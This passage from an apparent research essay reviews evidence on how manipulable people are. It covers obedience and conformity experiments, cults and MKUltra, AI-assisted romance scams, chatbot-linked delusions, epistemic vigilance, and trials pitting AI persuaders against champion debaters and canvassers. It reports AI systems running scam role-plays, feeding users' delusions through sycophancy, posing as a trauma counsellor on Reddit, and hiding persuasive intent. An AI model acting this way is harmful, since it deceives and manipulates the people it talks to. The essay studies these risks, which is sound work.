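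In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men in New Haven for what he called a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give an electric shock to another participant for every wrong answer, raising the voltage with each one from 15 up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other participant was an accomplice. If the man hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with a request to continue and ending with the claim that he had no other choice. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts. Milgram described a version of the experiment to psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would go that far.

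Milgram then varied the situation while keeping the orders much the same. Full obedience fell to 30% when participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, to about 21% when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, and to 10% when two other supposed volunteers refused to go on. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 versions of the experiment in 2014 and found that 43.6% of 740 participants obeyed fully. The telephone version is closest to what a chatbot could do, although those participants had met the experimenter and were in his laboratory.

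For ethical reasons, later researchers have repeated only the first part of Milgram's experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger stopped his participants at 150 volts, just after the victim first demanded to be let out. Seventy percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. A Polish team reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people went as far as the tenth switch.

The main criticisms concern what the participants believed. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going. She and her colleagues also found that participants convinced the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so some people obeyed because they doubted the set-up. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (a different Haslam) argue that many of the others who obeyed continued because they thought they were helping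 science. That would explain why the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order, worked worst, with nobody who heard it in Burger's replication carrying on.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s used a group in place of an authority. A student said which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Students followed the group in 37% of their answers, though people judging alone were almost never wrong. About a quarter of the students never followed it. One ally who answered correctly cut the rate to about 5%. Students also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, so many of those who conformed aloud had gone along with the group without believing it. Franzen and Mader found a rate of 33% in Switzerland in 2023, which fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

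These effects are much larger than those of any advert or canvasser, and they took less than an hour to produce. But they depended on a setting the researchers controlled completely, and they ended when the participant left it. Someone with many fake accounts could imitate Asch's unanimous group online, but the target could still ask a friend, and in Asch's experiments one dissenter removed most of the effect.

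### Cults, captivity and hypnosis

Cult recruiters try to make lasting changes in people. In the 1970s many people accused the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, of brainwashing its recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this by following about 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

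Many others had turned down the invitation to attend, so the share of everyone approached who stayed was far lower. Barker concluded that brainwashing could not be the explanation, since the same workshop failed with most of those who attended. The few who stayed did change their lives completely, some marrying a partner the church's leader had chosen. The workshops may have worked partly by finding people who were already looking for something like the church.

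Captors have more power over people than recruiters do. During the Korean War, Chinese officials held American prisoners for up to three years. They separated the men from their leaders and friends, rewarded cooperation with food and better treatment, and made them attend lectures and write confessions. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, concluded that these methods had produced much collaboration but very few conversions. He later called them coercive persuasion. About 4,400 Americans came home, and 21 chose to stay with the other side.

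In 1953 the CIA feared that the communists had discovered mind control, so it started its own programme, MKUltra. Its researchers tried LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, often on people who had not consented. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron heavily drugged patients, gave them repeated electroshock and played them recorded messages for weeks. Many lost large parts of their memory, but he could not give them new beliefs. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKUltra, eventually judged its methods too unpredictable to be useful. Few research programmes have had as much money or as few restraints. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, so the public record is incomplete, but nothing in what survives suggests that MKUltra found a way to control anyone.

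Many trials have found that hypnosis relieves pain, and the 10% to 15% of people who respond most strongly can have vivid changes in what they see or feel. But it doesn't seem to take away their ability to refuse. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe. Five out of six obeyed, but so did all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. They trusted the experimenters not to let anyone come to harm, so the laboratory setting, rather than hypnosis, probably explains the obedience.

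In these cases, large numbers of people yielded only when someone else controlled their surroundings, and most of them changed their behavior but not their beliefs. A few people changed deeply and lastingly, after considerable time. An AI that can only send text is in roughly the same position as a cult recruiter or a swindler, who depends on finding those few people.

### AI in romance scams

Most of the work in a romance scam is conversation. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in a Myanmar compound and found that 87% of them worked on the early stages, making contact and building trust by text. Senior staff then took over to get the money. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI running the whole relationship. The main obstacle was that trafficked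 workers were still cheaper.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build the trust by itself. Over a week, 22 people chatted by text with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models that are now well out of date. Both tried to befriend the participant, and on the last day each asked them to install a harmless app. About 10 people (46%) did so for the AI and about 4 (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

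The gap is based on six people. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The researchers had also asked participants to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment left out the stage at which most real targets stop replying. Installing an app is a much smaller commitment than sending money. The human partners were novices, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced scammer.

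The study is still useful evidence about patience. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener who was interested in everything. An AI can give everyone that much attention at once, which a worker handling dozens of conversations can't do.

Current models will often do this kind of work if asked. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, gave ten models the role of a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, but the same model played both buyer and seller, so this figure measures how willing the models were to run a scam, not how many people would fall for it. One model, Grok, refused every time. The cost is more informative about human fraud, since all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, including the buyer's side.

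### Chatbots and delusions

Some people have come out of long conversations with a chatbot believing that it is conscious, or that they have made a great scientific discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 such cases, collected by a support group called the Human Line Project. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports of harm sent to the same group. Delusions were clearly present in 102, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Many reports described isolation or broken relationships, and four described a suicide. Morrin and colleagues stress that the reports were voluntary and unverified, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it.

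The largest number in circulation comes from OpenAI, which estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts this to about 560,000 people out of 800 million. The figure could be that high even if chatbots had no effect, because many users would have psychosis anyway. The World Health Organization has estimated that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world, more than 2.5 million of them would have it.

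Medical records give much smaller numbers. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013%. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and to set off new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy. A Danish study of about 54,000 psychiatric patients, which Futurism reported, found 38 with apparent harm of some kind, including 11 whose delusions got worse, according to PsyPost. Both studies must have missed cases, because they depended on clinicians recording that a patient used a chatbot.

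The direction of cause is also uncertain. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed young American adults and screened them for early signs of psychosis. Those at higher risk were no more likely to have tried a chatbot, but among chatbot users, 22% of the higher-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Heavy use might bring on symptoms, or people who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more because they are lonely and can't sleep. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, which is consistent with both explanations.

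*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was brought on by drugs, and whose chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors. A review, *Characterizing the spiral*, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users is a plausible mechanism for delusional spirals. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* models this tendency and finds that even a perfectly rational user can end up confident in something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still pick only the truths that favour the user's theory. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested recent chatbots on conversations from 18 people who had reported such spirals, and found that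 the chatbots still behaved in ways that feed the spirals.

On this evidence, chatbots probably make some vulnerable people worse off, though nobody knows how many. But the chatbots were mostly agreeing with ideas the user had already begun to form. That is easier than leading someone to a belief the persuader has chosen, and these cases are not evidence that a chatbot could do so.

### What cheap, patient labour would change

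Suppose AI never becomes better at persuading people than an ordinary scam worker, but costs much less. In Herley's example, the scammer reached 80 of the 2,000 people who would have paid. If pursuing a target cost almost nothing, the scammer could profitably pursue everybody, and all 2,000 could become victims. That is 25 times as many, without the scammer becoming more skilled or anyone becoming more susceptible. The average effect across all 200 million people would still be far too small to measure.

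The formula also shows how cheap the labour has to be. If one person in 10,000 would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable once a success brings in about 10,000 times the cost of a failure. At $20 per failed attempt, Herley's illustrative figure, each victim would have to yield $200,000. At about 1.5 cents, the cost of each of Squire's conversations, $150 would be enough. A romance lasting weeks would cost far more than a few messages about garden furniture, but even at $10 a person the break-even point would be $100,000, which is less than the average loss in the FBI's investment complaints.

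Scammers would then have less reason to use absurd stories or to drop anyone who expresses doubt. A more believable approach would draw more replies from people who later back out, but handling those replies would no longer be expensive. People who are too cautious for today's scams, or not rich enough to be worth a worker's time, could become targets of long, attentive courtship. Volunteers who try to waste scammers' time by playing along would achieve much less, since each conversation would cost the scammers almost nothing.

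Not all the costs would fall. Squire's figure leaves out the cost of setting up accounts and moving the money. Gressel and colleagues also expect people to keep handling the final stage, because the insiders described it as too critical to leave to a machine. If every syndicate automated the earlier stages, the same susceptible people would hear from dozens of them, and each syndicate would earn less. The public might also grow warier of strangers online. Cheap labour alone can't raise the number of victims above the number of people who would yield to an ordinary swindler. Current fraud is probably well below that limit, because so many of those people have never had a swindler's full attention.

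## Why people may be hard to manipulate

Most people never pay a swindler, and evolution may be part of the reason. Humans have always depended on what they are told by others, who have often wanted something in return. If natural selection equipped people to cope with this, it should be hard for a person or an AI to find a simple trick that works on nearly everybody.

### The evolutionary argument

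The reasoning goes back to work on animal signals by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs in the 1970s and 1980s. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, applied it to human communication. One of them, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, developed it into a book against the popular belief that people are gullible (Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday*, 2020). The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, extended it to machines. In outline:

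1. Communicators often have interests that conflict with those of their listeners.
2. Listeners who are easy to exploit lose out.
3. Natural selection therefore favours listeners who check sources and claims.
4. These checks also work against new kinds of persuader.
5. So cheap, general ways of controlling people should be rare.

Conflicts of interest arise even between close relatives. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier gave the example of pregnancy. A foetus benefits from taking more of its mother's resources than is best for her to give, and it has no honest way to signal how much it needs. Each produces large amounts of hormones to counter the other's, and the outcome stays much the same. A signal is worth believing if it is hard to fake, even when it passes between predator and prey. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs hunt them, which a sick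 or injured animal can't do, so the dogs can take the jumping as evidence that a chase would fail.

People may be honest so often that listeners have little to guard against. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), a reply to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian's criticism of the vigilance theory, argues that honesty is largely a result of vigilance. This is plausible because a liar who expects to be caught has less reason to lie, but it is hard to test without a society of gullible listeners for comparison.

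The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because being exploited now and then is no great disadvantage if listening usually pays. Suppose a useful message is worth *G* to the listener, a harmful one costs *L*, and a share *h* of the messages the listener believes are harmful. Believing them pays on average as long as

h < G ÷ (G + L)

If a harmful message does ten times as much harm as a useful one does good, listeners still benefit on average as long as fewer than one message in 11 is harmful. Selection would favour listeners who avoided more of the harmful messages without giving anything up, but checking messages takes time and attention, so selection would not remove exploitation altogether. Sperber and colleagues claim only that communication has to benefit both sides on average, which is compatible with one person in several thousand losing their savings to a fraudster every year.

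In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier argues that human ancestors probably started out as closed to communication as chimpanzees, which don't even understand pointing. He thinks they became more open as they got better at checking what they heard, rather than starting out gullible and slowly learning to resist more skilful liars. He compares this to diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, while a rat or a human will try almost anything and so has to be much more careful about what it eats.

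If gullibility came first, people who are too tired or distracted to think should fall back on believing what they are told, whereas if Mercier is right, they should become stubborn. He cites the failures of brainwashing and subliminal advertising, both of which were supposed to work by bypassing thought. He even doubts that the American prisoners who stayed with their captors after the Korean War were real converts, since they had collaborated and could expect a court martial at home.

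Distraction may make people credulous mainly about things that don't matter to them. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seem to count against Mercier, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about Hopi words, and then learned whether each was true or false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if belief came first and doubt took effort. But learning that a Monishna is not a star tells people nothing else. When Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements like "Patrick is a good father", which would tell people something about Patrick if it were false, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

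### What people check

As part of understanding a claim, people compare it with what they already believe. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is only 22. To make sense of this, you recall what you know about Gil and about doctors, so you notice the conflict without looking for it. You then have to doubt either Lucy or your earlier belief. This check is little help on subjects a person knows nothing about. It also leads people to reject unfamiliar truths and doesn't catch falsehoods that fit what they already suspect.

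People also judge whether a speaker is competent and means them well. Three-year-olds already prefer information from people who have been right before and who seem kind. Adults adjust their trust to the situation. For example, they might believe a brother about most things but not when he advises them to fold at poker. People also use cruder cues, such as faces. Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people faces for a tenth of a second, and the resulting ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently form these impressions quickly, though the impressions may not be accurate.

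If a claim fails both checks, the speaker can still give reasons for it. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people readily give up a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, even one they felt sure of, when someone shows them a good argument for the right one. They are more cautious without an argument. After hearing someone else's estimate of the Nile's length, they move their own about a third of the way towards it, though halfway would be sensible if both knew equally little. Listeners can check whether a conclusion follows from the facts offered, so demanding reasons protects them well against bad arguments. It protects them poorly against cherry-picking, because they can't see which facts the speaker left out.

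People check what they are told more carefully when more is at stake. Someone about to lend money has a very good reason to check, while someone who hears a radio report about a sport they don't follow has no reason to make the effort.

### Whether people can spot lies

People are not good at spotting lies, though we might expect them to be if evolution had equipped them to resist deception. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths with no special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

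The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with his truth-default theory. People believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie. In *When to believe lies*, Levine notes that participants in these experiments leaned towards believing people even after being told that some of them might be lying.

Believing by default is sensible if most people are honest. The table applies Bond and DePaulo's figures to a world where half of all statements are lies and to one where a tenth are.

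| Strategy | Correct if half are lies | Correct if one in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each statement as the participants did | 54% | 60% |
| Believe everything | 50% | 90% |

In ordinary life, people probably believe others more than 60% of the time, since they would doubt less often than in a test of lie detection. But anyone this bad at reading faces and voices would do better to believe most people and suspect only those with a reason to lie.

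The experiments also leave out most of the checks that people normally use. Participants typically judge a stranger's statement without knowing much about the subject, having anything to lose or being able to ask somebody else. They can go only by how the speaker looks and sounds, which is weak evidence because liars have good reason to hide signs of lying. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which adults failed to detect lies told by three-year-olds. Failing to detect lies in this way doesn't mean that people have no other checks.

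Levine disagrees with Sperber and colleagues about what happens before suspicion arises. Sperber's group compares listening to walking through a crowd, where people watch out for collisions without thinking about it and pay closer attention when someone moves erratically. They ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. Either way, a persuader who gives no cause for suspicion will usually be believed. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

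### A persuader the checks did not evolve for

An AI may be unusually good at avoiding suspicion. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), an analysis of 153 samples, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A fluent chatbot rarely seems incompetent, even when what it writes is false.

AI can also fake signals that used to take time and effort. A long, thoughtful letter was once good evidence that the writer cared, because it took an evening to write. Weeks of patient attention were even better evidence. AI can produce both with almost no effort, so they no longer distinguish a friend from a fraud, just as jumping would not show that a gazelle was healthy if sick gazelles could do it too. Natural selection could not have prepared people for this.

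The interviewer from 80,000 Hours raised a similar objection with Mercier, comparing modern persuasion to snack foods designed to be irresistible. Mercier replied that people cope with modern food better than one might expect, since even most overweight people eat only about 10% too much. This is not very reassuring, because a small daily excess is enough to make many people obese. A slight weakness in judgement could likewise do a lot of damage if something exploited it every day.

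Mercier's better reply is that people can stop relying on a signal once it becomes worthless. Convincing fake photographs have been possible for decades, yet people still believe a picture in a newspaper they trust, because the newspaper would suffer if the picture turned out to be fake. If all such sources lost their credibility, he expects that people would stop changing their minds rather than believe everything. That would protect them from manipulators but also make it harder to tell them anything true and important. People also need time to find out that a signal has lost its value, and the victims of a new kind of fraud are often the ones who find out.

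So the fourth premise is only partly right. People can check a claim against what they know in the same way whether it comes from a person or a machine, but their ability to judge a speaker's goodwill is much less likely to carry over to machines.

### Trusted sources

Barnes applies the evolutionary argument only to short contact with people or machines the listener has no reason to trust, and only to changes in important actions. She thinks friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do, though there is little good data on this. An AI companion or assistant might come to have similar influence.

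An assistant that is right about things its user can check, such as train times and recipes, could earn the user's trust on subjects they can't check. This is a reasonable way to judge competence, and people judge doctors in much the same way. But a good record on train times is no evidence of good intentions when the subject is politics or money. The AI trained on the investment game exploited this kind of trust.

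Trust can also stop people from evaluating what they are told. Sperber and colleagues describe how religious leaders and gurus can acquire reputations far beyond anything their followers have tested. If such a leader says something that seems absurd, followers can doubt the leader or decide that they haven't understood. Many choose the second, and accept a claim whose meaning they couldn't explain.

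The usual reply is that trust takes a long time to earn and is easily lost. People also consider whether a source would suffer for misleading them, as a friend would. The assistant that quietly argued with voters for eight weeks barely changed their views, but it had no close relationship with them. The evolutionary argument therefore gives much less reason to expect people to resist a trusted companion than a stranger.

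### Beliefs that cost little

Many people believe bizarre things, but Mercier argues that this is compatible with good defences against manipulation, because most of these beliefs have little effect on what people do. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour directly, from reflective ones, which people may hold just as confidently without acting on them. In the Reason essay, he notes that people who think the CIA destroyed the World Trade Center aren't afraid that it will silence them for saying so. Most of those who accused a Washington pizza restaurant of hiding a child abuse ring did no more than leave one-star reviews.

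These beliefs may even benefit the people who hold them. Someone who says that the Earth is flat loses the respect of most people but gains a group of friends, who have more reason to trust someone with few other people to turn to. Better evidence would do little to change that person's mind, because evidence wasn't what attracted them to the belief.

This explanation becomes untestable if we assume that every false belief that spreads has few consequences for the believer. Some clearly have serious consequences. In 2016 a believer in the pizza conspiracy went to the restaurant and fired a rifle, and victims of investment fraud risk their life savings on false beliefs. Mercier attributes vaccine refusal mostly to people's own intuitions rather than to clever persuaders, but he told 80,000 Hours that he has no great explanation for why homoeopathy is so popular in France.

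The distinction still matters for interpreting experiments on AI persuasion. Most people would suffer almost no personal harm from being wrong about a government policy, because one vote hardly ever decides anything. If they are therefore less wary of persuasion about policy, a chatbot that moves their opinion of a policy by 10 points might move them much less on where to keep their pension. Their policy opinions are still important, since governments act on them when enough voters share them.

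### Raising people's resistance

People can sometimes be made harder to persuade, most simply by warning them that somebody is about to try. Josh Compton and Bobi Ivanov found in 2012 that a warning made people more resistant than a control group, even when it came without any arguments to use in their defence.

Inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by first showing them a weak version of an opposing argument together with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961, partly in response to the prisoners who had stayed with their captors in Korea. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculated people resisted later persuasion better than unprepared people by about 0.43 standard deviations. The protection seemed to weaken after about two weeks.

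McGuire's early experiments used beliefs his participants had never needed to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth. But inoculation has also worked in politics. During the 1988 American presidential campaign, Michael Pfau and colleagues found that it protected people about equally well against arguments it had rebutted and arguments it had not mentioned. This would be useful against an AI, because nobody can anticipate and rebut every argument it might make.

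Newer versions teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of particular arguments. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested short videos on techniques such as emotional language, and viewers became about 5% better on average at identifying them in invented social media posts. That gain is small, and people who recognise a technique may still be swayed by it. Some training may only make people more suspicious in general. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of online games meant to teach people to spot fake news. Players rated more fake stories as false, but also more true ones, and were no better at telling the two apart. Where most news is true, such training could easily do more harm than good.

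Labelling messages as written by AI seems to help even less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told an AI wrote the message, some were told a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though nearly 95% of those who saw one believed it.

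This makes sense if people were responding to the arguments, because knowing who wrote an argument doesn't make it worse. It also resembles the finding that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it. An AI label might matter more in a romance scam, where the victim has to believe that a real person loves them. Even there it wouldn't protect everyone, since many users of companion apps become attached to a partner they know is a machine.

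## How AI persuaders compare with skilled people

People's defences developed for dealing with other people, so a natural test of an AI persuader is to give it the same task as a skilled human. Researchers have repeated this test with increasingly skilled people. AI systems roughly matched ordinary people at first, and by 2026 they were beating champion debaters in short text conversations.

That is persuasion beyond expert level, but not necessarily superhuman manipulation. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) ranks human persuaders from the average person, to the average professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat, to the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person. A persuader would count as superhuman only if it were meaningfully better than the best humans in several important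 ways.

### Early comparisons

Most early studies compared written messages. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for studies up to May 2025 and pooled seven, with 17,422 participants in total. AI and humans were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

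That average combines very different comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most comparisons tested a single message, not a conversation. The results varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI did better in conversation, but they were testing the effects of model, format and topic together with only 12 results, and they warn that the pattern may be spurious.

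The human opponents were often weak too. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, described in Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 sometimes had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. It was more likely than a human to increase agreement, but the human debaters had no financial reason to try hard, which makes them a poor benchmark.

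In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. A human or an AI model chatted with them and pushed one option, which was correct for some questions and wrong for others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that option.

| Option the persuader pushed | Quiz takers chose it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With a paid human |
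|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This may be because the humans steered 85% of quiz takers to the right answers, which left little room for improvement, rather than because Claude was especially good at deceiving people. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable, which suggests that an advantage in one exchange may not last through many. The human persuaders were motivated but were ordinary members of an online panel.

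Lin and colleagues had AI systems talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political adverts. But a conversation can easily be more persuasive than an advert, which lasts seconds and can't respond to objections.

The other study took place on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts there using GPT-4o, and dropped the study after a backlash. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for how often they changed minds. When OpenAI had paid raters judge similar arguments by the same model, it reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also lied about themselves, with one claiming to be a trauma counsellor,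 so some of their success may have come from false credentials. The comparison wasn't randomised, and many of the users the accounts outperformed were probably making little effort.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest set AI against much stronger opponents in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten positions on British policy with a partner for about 14 minutes. They were not told whether the partner was human or AI. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

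The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The experts had time to research the issues in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

| Persuader | Selection or training | Effect compared with a neutral chat |
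|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Won through the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship experience, some practice chats | 8.3 |
| 43 coached debaters | Further practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructed to use information | About 13 |

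Coaching helped the debaters, but not enough. They could practise against the AI, review their own past conversations and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI had led them by 6.0 points before the coaching, and it still led by 4.1 points afterwards. Its lead over the canvassers was 5.9 points. (These leads come from comparisons within each experiment, so they differ slightly from what the table gives by subtraction.)

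Human skill in this task varied surprisingly little. Coached champions were only 5 points ahead of ordinary people, and tournament winners were about a point behind uncoached champions. The AI's lead over the coached champions was almost as large as the coached champions' lead over people with no training.

Headroom is measured from the best human, though, and a group's average could hide an exceptional persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much individuals within each group differed and found that no human persuader did better than the AI. Across the groups, the standard deviation between individuals was about 0.7 points. If the coached debaters varied that much, the best of the 43 would be about 1.5 points above their average, at roughly 11 points. Each coached debater had only about 25 conversations, so individual differences are hard to measure precisely, but a person would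 have needed to be far outside the estimated range to beat the AI.

The canvassers' result understates their skill, because they had learned to persuade by talking and couldn't use much of what they were good at when typing. Debaters may also have been more used to policy arguments than canvassers were. Neither group was a sample of the best salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better.

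### Why the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters' messages averaged 59 words and took almost two minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters.

Even under those limits, the AI had an effect of nearly 10 points, about twice what ordinary people achieved in the earlier experiment. It matched the best humans tested without writing more than they did. When the limits were lifted, writing faster and at greater length put it ahead of them.

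The longer messages contained more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by a little over half as much. Participants also thought the restricted version seemed more human, but this evidently didn't make up for the loss of arguments.

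Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. If people judge a case by the length of the list, a persuader could exploit that shortcut with padding, while finding the one argument that matters to someone is closer to good advocacy. The experiments can't separate these explanations, nor can they separate the effect of the claims from the effects of speed and length.

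In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. Deep canvassing, by contrast, had no detectable effect without the exchange of stories. Stories may work better in person, or better at reducing prejudice than at changing opinions of a policy.

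In the later contest, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for differences in such language did not reduce its lead. This gives little support to Liu and colleagues' earlier suggestion that AI wins because it sounds more certain.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

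Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is estimated much more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

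Much of the AI's advantage came from larger donations. Donors gave about 13 pence more on average after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and six more people in every hundred gave something. Participants could give at most £1, which the researchers had just handed them. The firm's real campaigns had brought in an average of about £36 per donor, and people may respond differently when asked for that much of their own money.

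Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a more public act in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI spent about seven minutes trying to get each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

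Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and 19.7 points in the 2026 one. The newer experiment used a different set of models, instructions and petitions, so the increase doesn't show that AI had improved. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, gives the share who signed as about 21% without the persuasive conversation and 40% with it, which fits the 2026 result. The persuasion rate would then be

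19 ÷ (100 − 21) ≈ 24%

So about a quarter of the people who would not otherwise have signed did. That is high for a few minutes of text, and well above the 13.4% for the 1920s voter registration cards.

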